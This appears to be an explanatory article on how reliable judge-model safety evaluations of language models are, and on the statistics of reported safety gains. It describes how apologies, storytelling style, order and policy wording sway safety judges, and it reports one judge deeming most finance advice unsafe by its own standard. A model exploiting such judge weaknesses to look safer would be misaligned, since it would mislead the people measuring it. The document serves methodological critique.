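Newly written responses have no harm labels, so researchers usually use a judge model, which either compares two responses or labels one as safe or harmful. Its verdict can depend on artefacts, which are features unrelated to harm, such as an apology, a literary style or the order of the responses.

### An apology before a harmful answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models from five families, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts and compared 2,303 pairs of responses from various models. Half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

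One prompt asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and a model wrote them. The researchers made a second version by putting "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the unchanged tweets, so both versions contained the same misinformation.

The researchers used changes like this in two tests. In the tie test, a judge compares a response with an altered copy of it. The instructions allow the judge to declare a tie, which is the right answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses. A judge that always prefers the altered copy scores 100, and one that always declares a tie scores 0.

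In the win-rate test, a judge compares responses from two different models. The researchers add the artefact to every response from one model and record how much that model's win rate changes. They do the same for the other model and average the two changes. This test is closer to practice because real pairs differ in content as well as wording, and because it measures the change in win rate, which is the number that papers report.

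These are the results for eight of the judges. In the order column, a positive number means the judge favoured whichever response came first.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Order, win-rate test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
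| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

(The paper's text puts the largest apology effect at 98 points, but its table has 97.)

The effect is much larger in the tie test because the two responses differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference for apologies decides the result. In a real pair, a difference in content often outweighs that preference. Many safe responses also already begin with an apology, and adding another may change little. If the apology mattered only in pairs that the judge would otherwise have called ties, and each tie counted as half a win, a shift of 15 points would mean that the apology decided about 30% of the comparisons.

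A shift of that size is as large as many reported safety gains. If a win rate depended only on whether responses were harmful, a model would have to lower its rate of harmful responses by 30 percentage points to gain the 15 points that GPT-4 Turbo awarded for one sentence.

Other artefacts mattered less. Adding a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and a closing offer of further help changed it by at most 2 points. Length had equally little effect, although judge models have a reputation for preferring long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen the responses without adding information. Longer answers usually contain more information, so earlier studies may have measured a preference for the extra information rather than for length.

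How often a judge agreed with people did not predict how well it resisted artefacts. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but strongly favoured apologies in the tie test, while Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement and was almost unaffected by apologies. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. When two responses were equally safe, judges were supposed to declare a tie, but annotators were supposed to prefer the better response unless the two were very similar.

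Some verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated the same comparison, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so its win rates moved by only 0.5%.

### The same content in another style

Style can change the verdict of a judge that labels one response at a time, even though response order can't. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models built to detect harmful responses. Another language model rewrote each of 100 responses as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A majority of three annotators had labelled half of the originals harmful. A person who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the new versions and agreed with at least 99% of the original labels.

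The lists slightly improved the judges' accuracy, and the news style had mixed effects. The stories caused the most trouble:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | As a story | Safe responses flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

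There were only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase comes from 12 responses and WildGuard's 10-point increase comes from five. This makes the exact sizes of the increases uncertain. But the person's labels hardly changed, so a change in harm is unlikely to explain them.

Errors like these can produce an apparent safety gain. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are harmful, and training makes all its responses more literary but no safer. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 42% of the responses before training and 29% afterwards. A paper would report that harm fell by 13 percentage points, although the true rate stayed at 30%.

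### Why preference training makes the problem worse

Random errors by a judge make a real difference between two models look smaller, just as random label errors shrink a gain in ranking accuracy. But two equally harmful models would still each win about 50% of comparisons.

A judge's scores can show a difference in harm where there is none, because preference training changes other features that judges react to. In Chehbouni and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on all of HH made "sorry" far more common in GPT-2 large's outputs. Training can also change a model's tone, the wording of its refusals and the length of its answers. The trained model then differs from the baseline in these features on many prompts, whether or not it differs in harm.

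In this invented example, the two models are equally harmful, but the new one apologises on 40% of prompts where the old one does not. The judge prefers the apologetic response in 80% of those pairs and splits the others evenly:

| Pairs | Share of prompts | New model's wins | Contribution to win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model apologises | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| No difference in apologies | 60% | 50% | 30% |
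| Total | 100% | | 62% |

Using more prompts would not help. It would reduce the random variation around 62%, but the correct figure is 50%.

OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to replace bare refusals with useful, safe alternatives. A judge that associates apologies with safety could undervalue this change, while one that penalises apologies, like Command R, might overrate it.

Researchers can check their own results for this bias by removing opening apologies from both models' responses, or adding one to all of the baseline's responses, and then measuring the win rate again. If the new model's lead mostly disappears, the judge was probably reacting to the apology.

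### Near-chance accuracy and high agreement

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on responses to prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance, with an average accuracy given as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent too. It gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,642 and 6,442. The correct total is 6,642, the sum of the 2,370 responses the researchers labelled and the 4,272 they hired people to label. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses, giving 78% for the 1,437 harmful ones and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones.

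The accuracy is low partly because of how the researchers chose the responses. They collected human labels only for responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out the refusals and irrelevant answers that made up most of the output and are usually easy to label. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged most of the responses that remained. For the main comparison, the researchers drew 2,746 of these, half harmful and half harmless.

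The same judge could therefore do well on a more ordinary sample. Suppose a model writes 900 plain refusals and 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. If a judge correctly labels every refusal but only 55% of the flagged responses, which are hard to decide, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%.

The hard cases can still determine the reported harm rate. In this example, StrongREJECT would report a harmful-response rate of 10%. If people found only 22% of the flagged responses harmful, as in the audit, the true rate would be about 2%, assuming StrongREJECT missed no harmful ones. The audit can't test that assumption because nobody labelled the responses StrongREJECT passed as safe.

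The definition of harm may also have lowered the accuracy. The human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the information would work in practice. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with some of those labels even if it understood the response correctly.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether responses gave useful help with a harmful request, and told it to judge "content, not tone". A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa was 0.92 for English prompts and at least 0.81 for Chinese and mixed-language prompts.

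*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe and unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority verdict of three judge models matched human labels about 94% of the time, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares two judge models with three people on 80 examples. The judges gave exactly the same 1-to-5 severity score as a person on about 85% to 87% of the examples, and agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

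These results show that a judge can apply a clear standard much as people do. In *IndicSafeEval*, the human raters had the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge, which removes disagreements about the definition of harm. Most of these judges also labelled single responses, which is often easier than choosing the worse of two bad responses. The samples included ordinary responses, not only ones another judge had flagged.

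But a judge can agree with people for the wrong reason, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out. Suppose half the responses in a validation sample are safe, and apologies appear in 80% of the safe responses but only 10% of the harmful ones. A judge that labelled every response with an apology safe and every other response harmful would be right 85% of the time. If training then taught a model to apologise before half of its harmful answers, the same judge would miss half of them. A validation sample therefore needs responses from the newly trained model, as well as harmful responses with apologies and safe ones without.

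Some researchers cite agreement figures without measuring agreement on their own data. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) justify using GPT-4o as a judge partly by citing the agreement of over 80% reported in SORRY-Bench, an earlier safety benchmark. That figure was measured on other models' responses, so it is weak evidence of whether the changes produced by their training method affect GPT-4o's judgments.

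### Agreement when harm is rare

Two judges can agree on a high percentage of responses and still disagree about many of the harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues checked Claude's verdicts on 250 responses against GPT-4o's, and the two agreed on 95.2%. But one model called 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, so most of the agreement was about safe responses. These totals imply that both called the same 14 responses unsafe and disagreed about 12 others, which is nearly half of the 26 that either called unsafe. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67.

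*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used 56 prompts about violence and other overt harms, and 300 that asked either for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses that the judges assessed.

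The judges agreed on the safety of 92% of the English responses about overt harms, but only 74% of those involving advice or decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two judges, was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for advice and decisions. A value near zero means the judges agreed about as often as they would by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model is unfit to give advice in these fields, a standard the other judges generally did not apply.

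Individual judges were inconsistent too. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one English response safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version had none either. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so their results show that judges disagreed and were inconsistent, but not which verdicts were right.

### Rewording the rules and changing the layout

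A verdict can also depend on the wording of the safety policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written policy. They reworded the policy, for example by moving an exception to the beginning, and three annotators checked that each new version kept the original meaning.

Rewording the instructions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the researchers repeated the same instructions. The four main judges were small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, although 31% of its verdict changes still came from clear cases.

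The judges did respond to the content of the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In the first part of their test data, people found half the cases ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the source dataset, so rewording might change fewer verdicts in ordinary use.

If the same judge scores two models using the same policy wording, the wording may affect both scores similarly, so that part of its effect cancels out in the comparison. A comparison between two papers that word their policies differently lacks this cancellation.

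*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept their verdicts when responses were changed in ways that shouldn't affect them. The judges were fairly stable when giving yes-or-no verdicts on two sets of harmful requests, and less stable when grading essays from 1 to 6. On most of the tests, changes to spacing and indentation reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. No judge was the most reliable on every test. The results are preliminary because the study used only about ten original examples from most of the datasets.

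### A judge from the same family

A judge may favour responses from its own family of models, or from models trained on its labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant acknowledge that this could have affected their results, because some judges compared a response from their own family with one from another. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini judged its own responses and gave the same safety verdict to all its advice responses in all six languages. This is consistent with favouring its own responses but doesn't prove it, because three other judges were almost as uniform.

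The risk is greater when the same model labels the training data and judges the trained model. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o score five responses to each prompt for harm and built their preference pairs from responses with clearly different scores. They also name GPT-4o as their safety judge. If GPT-4o gives low harm scores to a certain kind of refusal, training will make that refusal more common, and GPT-4o will then count the increase as a safety gain.

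Hu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's scores depended on the wording of its instructions. The scores under two wordings had a correlation of 0.91 when GPT-4o judged only the final response, but 0.67 when it judged the model's reasoning and response together. Hu and colleagues used the combined score to select the training pairs. A correlation of 0.67 means one set of scores accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the other. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out a bias that both wordings share.

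*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a way to measure whether judge models favour related models. Three language models each write training data for a separate student model, then all three judge the students in pairs. If judge A gives its own student a 60% win rate against judge B's student, while judge B gives A's student only 45%, each judge relatively favours the student it helped to train. This gap can't be used to tell which judge is more accurate, so measuring the students' harm would still require human labels.

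Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a judge from Anthropic to evaluate models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A judge from another company can still share biases, such as a preference for apologies, with the model that labelled the training data, so it needs its own checks.

### Swapping the order and using several judges

Researchers can largely remove the effect of order by having the judge model compare every pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. Suppose a new model wins 46% of comparisons when its responses come first and 75% when they come second. The average, 60.5%, favors neither model for its position. Choosing the order at random for each pair also works on average, but leaves more chance variation. Putting the new model in the same position every time leaves the whole bias in the result.

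Swapping the order of the responses can't correct for an apology's effect on the judge, because the apology moves with its response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found the 15-point shift even after averaging over both orders.

Another common remedy is to take the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

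Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of judges. The most robust combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because Claude tended to favour the second response and Llama the first. This panel agreed with people 70% of the time and was much less sensitive to artefacts than most single judges, but the order of the responses and the presence of apologies still affected it. Two of its members clearly favoured apologies in the tie test, so they could outvote the third.

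In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that contradicted the human labels. One judge classified 54% of all the responses in the comparison correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. A majority vote among these judges would not correct most of these shared errors.

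## How large must a gain be to exceed chance variation?

Part of any reported gain could be luck, even if the judge made no systematic mistakes. If a research team repeated a study, it would draw different prompts, and the models would write different responses. A judge model might change some of its verdicts. Training would also turn out differently with another random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples.

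### The usual interval

Suppose a new model wins 55% of comparisons on 500 prompts, with no ties. The standard error (SE) measures how far chance typically moves such a figure:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the win rate, here from 50.6% to 59.4%. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the win rate researchers would find by testing every prompt of the same kind. This interval lies just above 50%, so a lucky draw of prompts is an unlikely explanation for the lead. With only 50 prompts, the same win rate would have an interval of about 41% to 69%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

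The formula gives too wide an interval when ties count as half a win. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the actual spread of the scores instead. With 30% wins, 50% ties and 20% losses, the win rate is again 55%, but the interval is 51.9% to 58.1%.

Readers also need to check what an error bar shows. The bars that AI labs publish usually extend only one standard error each way, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. In the example without ties, they would run from 52.8% to 57.2%, and bars of that length contain the true value only about 68% of the time.

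Miller divides the chance variation in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)/n

Scores vary partly because some prompts provoke harm more often than others, and partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Random changes in the judge's verdicts add to the second kind of variation. Both kinds contribute to the spread of scores across prompts, so the usual interval covers both. It doesn't cover variation from the training seed, because a single training run affects all the responses at once.

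Some researchers instead run the same prompts several times and report how much the result varies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that neither this nor retraining with new seeds and testing on the same prompts captures the variation due to which prompts were sampled.

| Source of variation | Usual interval | Repeated runs on the same prompts | Retraining, same prompts |
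|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the researchers drew | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Which responses the model wrote | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Random changes in the judge's verdicts | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training seed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

### Two models on the same prompts

Two models often fail on the same prompts, and a comparison can make use of this. In an invented test of 500 prompts, the old model gives 100 harmful responses and the new one 80, a fall from 20% to 16%:

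| Harmful response from | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both models | 65 |
| Only the old model | 35 |
| Only the new model | 15 |
| Neither | 385 |

A researcher who treats the two rates as unrelated gets an interval of −0.8 to 8.8 points for the fall, which includes zero. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt first. The standard error then depends mainly on the 10% of prompts where the models differ:

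SE = √((0.10 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 1.4 points

The interval narrows to 1.3 to 6.7 points, with no new data.

A win rate is already a paired comparison, because the judge sees both models' responses to each prompt. But if two methods have win rates of 76% and 82% against the same baseline, the confidence interval for the 6-point gap should also come from the differences between the two methods' results on each prompt.

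Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable. In Pant's study, the best version gave three more harmless responses out of 50 than the starting model. The evidence for improvement would be strongest if that version did better on three prompts and worse on none. Even then, it would be weak, because three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time.

Published papers rarely include the prompt-by-prompt results that pairing requires. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and derived the rule of thumb that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the invented test, the rule gives 1.8 points, while the actual paired standard error is 1.4. Wang's data all come from tests with right answers, such as coding and mathematics, so the rule may not hold for tests of harmlessness.

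Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the variation further. Wang estimates that a difference on a 164-problem coding test must reach about 11 points to exceed chance variation without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) just to reduce noise. With one yes-or-no result per prompt, a single model's standard error depends only on its overall rate, so a lower temperature doesn't narrow the interval unless it changes the rate. In that case, the test no longer measures the behaviour that users see.

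### Prompts that come in groups

These formulas all assume that each prompt supplies independent evidence, but near-duplicate prompts and multiple turns of one conversation don't. If a model refuses one request for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded one.

When the groups are of equal size, Miller's correction is approximately:

SE for grouped prompts = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

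Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 500 comparisons in the first example came from 125 conversations of four comparisons each, as is typical in HH, and ρ were 0.5, the standard error would be 1.6 times as large. The interval would then run from 48.1% to 61.9%, and the 55% win rate would no longer be clearly above 50%.

Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Some safety tests have a similar structure. For example, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) uses 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. Several responses to the same prompt also form a group, so ten responses to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent results.

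### When harm is rare

If a model gives no harmful responses to 300 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if a harmful response were impossible. More generally, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that confidence intervals based on this formula usually understate the uncertainty badly on tests with fewer than a few hundred examples.

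A better method is to find the highest true rate of harmful responses that would not make the result very surprising. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 safe responses in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. In general, for n responses, all safe, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 100 responses give 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A model that passed all 300 prompts could still respond harmfully to 10,000 of a million similar requests.

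A more cautious method adds two imaginary harmful responses and two imaginary safe ones before applying the usual formula. For the same 300 responses, this gives an upper limit of 1.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this adjustment in an interval that also allows for the judge's errors, which Miller's method does not.

Comparing two low rates takes many more prompts. Researchers usually want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two models with harmful-response rates p₁ and p₂ and unrelated failures, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

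n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in harmful-response rate | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |

(Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. The answer should be about 727.)

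The rate of harmful responses halves in every row, but the safer the models, the more prompts it takes to detect the change. On 300 prompts, a fall from 2% to 1% means about three harmful responses instead of six. Pairing helps most if the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, but even then, detecting this fall takes about 780 prompts. Finding no significant difference between two mostly safe models on a few hundred prompts therefore doesn't show that they are equally safe.

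Harmlessness win rates have the same problem, because ties don't indicate which model is safer. In one comparison in *SHARD*, the new method had 0.7% wins, 97.5% ties and 1.8% losses. On 1,000 prompts, that would be 7 wins and 18 losses, so any evidence of a difference would come from 25 prompts.

Researchers can use harder prompts to provoke more failures, which makes differences easier to detect. The result then describes behaviour under attack, which may differ from behaviour in ordinary use.

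### How far results move with sampling and temperature

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. A few of these differences arose because the judge sometimes labelled identical responses inconsistently.

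Such changes largely cancel out in an overall rate. Even if a quarter of the 876 prompts each had a 50% chance of a harmful response, the standard deviation of the harmful-response rate due to sampling would be only 0.8 points. With 50 prompts, it would be 3.5 points.

Temperature can also change the rate itself. Larsen found that full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, perhaps because the responses were less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that models built on Llama were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while those built on Mistral showed no clear difference. A fair comparison therefore tests both models at the same temperature, preferably the one users will get.

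### How far results move with the training seed

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions with no safety content, which made them less safe. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. In the case with the largest difference between seeds, one copy complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%.

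The usual interval for the difference between those two copies is about 3.5 to 14.5 points, so a researcher would correctly conclude that the two models differ. But if the models had come from different training methods, the researcher might have credited the higher-scoring model's method with a 9-point gain, even though the seed alone can produce a gap that large.

Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 small models and measured how often they failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the seed used in safety training for 19% (interval 11% to 37%). These shares show that the order of the examples in safety training can matter, but they don't show how many points each source adds.

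*DACE* (2026) reports three training runs each for its own method and a rival, MAGIC. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the average attack success rate was 6.9% for DACE and 19.7% for MAGIC, with standard deviations between runs of 0.7 and 1.6 points. That gap is far too large for differences in random seed to explain easily. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the compliance rates were 94.1% and 94.2%, a difference the paper treats as noise. With only three runs per method, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between half and six times the measured one.

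A comparison between methods needs to include this variation:

SE² = (paired SE)² + 2s²/k

Here s is the standard deviation between training runs and k is the number of runs per method. In the invented test, the paired standard error was 1.4 points. If s is 1.5 points and the researchers train each method once, the interval for the 4-point fall widens to −1.0 to 9.0 points. With five runs per method, it narrows to 0.7 to 7.3 points.

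The effect of the training seed varies by test. Wang compared models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering test, they differed significantly more often than the usual interval would predict, and on another, less often.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Researchers often try several methods, settings or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and report the best. Suppose every version is only as good as the baseline, so each has a true win rate of 50%. With 500 prompts and no ties, a version needs a measured win rate of about 54.4% for its 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 50%.

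| Versions tried | Expected best win rate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 40% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 72% |

A 55% win rate is fairly good evidence of improvement if only one version was tested, but the best of 50 versions that are no better than the baseline would also reach 55% on average. The table assumes that the versions' chance errors are independent. In practice, the versions are usually tested on the same prompts and against the same baseline responses, so their errors are partly correlated and picking the best version inflates the win rate less than the table shows.

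The simplest remedy is to choose the best version on one set of prompts and report its result on another. Researchers can also raise the threshold for success. With 20 versions, a threshold of about 56.8% keeps the chance of a false success below 2.5%.

Hu and colleagues tested five learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model, on the same benchmark as their main results. Their main results use the best of the five. Average harmful-response rates ranged from 0.58% to 7.57%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference between settings. But the comparison with ordinary DPO is fair only if they tuned DPO's settings as thoroughly.

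### What recent papers report

Few papers in this field run statistical tests. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that 16% of 445 benchmark papers did. Recent papers on safety training vary in what they report. *HARC* (2026), for example, reports three training runs for its own method but one for each rival, so an unlucky run could make a rival look worse than it is.

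| Paper | What its error figures show | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| *DACE* | Variation between training seeds | Three for each of two methods, on one of three models |
| *HARC* | Variation between training seeds | Three for its own method, one for each rival |
| *SHARD* | Variation between fresh responses to 50 prompts | No repeats, because of the cost |
| Hu and colleagues | Apparently, variation between styles of attack | No repeats in the main results |
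| Zhao and colleagues | None in the main tables | No repeats in the main tables |

None of these error figures covers the chance variation from which prompts were sampled, though readers can sometimes estimate it. On SORRY-Bench's plain requests, Hu and colleagues report harmful-response rates of 2.50% for ordinary DPO and 1.82% for their method, using Llama 3.1 8B. That is 11 harmful responses against 8, a difference of three, as in Pant's study. Averaged over many styles of attack, their method does better on all four models, by nearly 6 points on Llama 2. This is stronger evidence, but weaker than thousands of independent responses would provide, because the attacks rework the same 440 requests.

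Zhao and colleagues use up to 300 prompts from each of seven benchmarks for their main averages. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the fall from 30.4% to 8.4% is far too large for the choice of prompts to explain, and more than twice the largest seed effect that Fraser and colleagues found. In a later, much closer comparison, the largest model had an average rate of 3.4% after further training on a mix of safety and general examples, against 4.6% for the nearest rival. If the models' failures were unrelated, the choice of prompts and responses alone would give this 1.2-point difference a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, not counting variation from the training seed.

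## Can a judge's errors be corrected?

Testing more prompts narrows the interval around the harmless rate measured by a judge, but that rate can still differ from the true one. Researchers who know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can use the measured rate to estimate the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in medicine in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

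### From the reported rate to the true one

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmless responses that it calls harmless. Its specificity is the share of truly harmful responses that it calls harmful. The harmless rate it reports combines the harmless responses it recognised with the harmful ones it missed:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If 70% of a model's responses are harmless, a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% reports 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%. If training raises the true rate to 80%, the judge reports 80%, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.5. The second figure is correct only because the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 80%. This judge makes models look safer than they are below that rate and less safe above it.

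Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a reported rate of 72.5%, the formula gives 0.525 / 0.75, or 70%. The same formula corrects a win rate when there are no ties, with "people prefer the new model's response" in place of "harmless".

The correction can produce impossible values. If this judge called 97% of a model's responses harmless, the formula would give 102.7%. That can happen with a very safe model, when the judge raises fewer false alarms than expected from its sensitivity. Lee and colleagues cap such values at 100%.

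### The human labels it needs

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. In this example, people label 200 randomly chosen responses and find 140 harmless and 60 harmful. The judge agrees on 133 of the harmless ones (95%) and 48 of the harmful ones (80%). It then labels another 2,000 responses by itself and calls 1,450 of them harmless (72.5%).

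Lee and colleagues' interval allows for chance variation in all three percentages. Its standard error is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the reported rate, θ the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge labelled n responses by itself, and the calibration set has m₀ harmful and m₁ harmless responses.

| Term under the root | Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance in the example |
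|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p)/n | The judge labelled only 2,000 responses | 19% |
| (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ | Specificity comes from only 60 harmful responses | 46% |
| θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ | Sensitivity comes from only 140 harmless responses | 35% |

Besides adding about two imaginary results of each kind to the judge's 2,000 verdicts, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group. They also shift the centre of the interval by

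2 × 1.96² × [θ × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]

which is −0.4 points here. The result is an interval of 63.6% to 75.8%. An interval that took the judge's verdicts as correct would run from 70.5% to 74.5%, which is much narrower but misses the true 70%.

Judging more responses hardly reduces the margin. Even an unlimited number would shrink it only from 6.1 points to 5.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a pilot of about ten responses of each kind, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most.

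That is difficult when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, people must read about 3,000 random responses to find 60 harmful ones. Reading only the responses the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out the harmful ones the judge missed, which are needed to estimate specificity.

### Youden's J

The denominator in the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that is no better than guessing. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a reported gain equals the true gain times J. Dividing the reported gain by J recovers the true gain but also enlarges any chance error in the reported rate.

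| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | A true 10-point gain appears as | A 2-point error in the reported rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 0.75 | 7.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 95% | 60% | 0.55 | 5.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 4 points | 5 points |
| 55% | 55% | 0.10 | 1 point | 20 points |

With a weak judge, the human labels in the calibration set can be more useful on their own. If people find 140 of 200 random responses harmless, the usual interval is 70% plus or minus 6.4 points. This is hardly wider than the interval that also used 2,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge.

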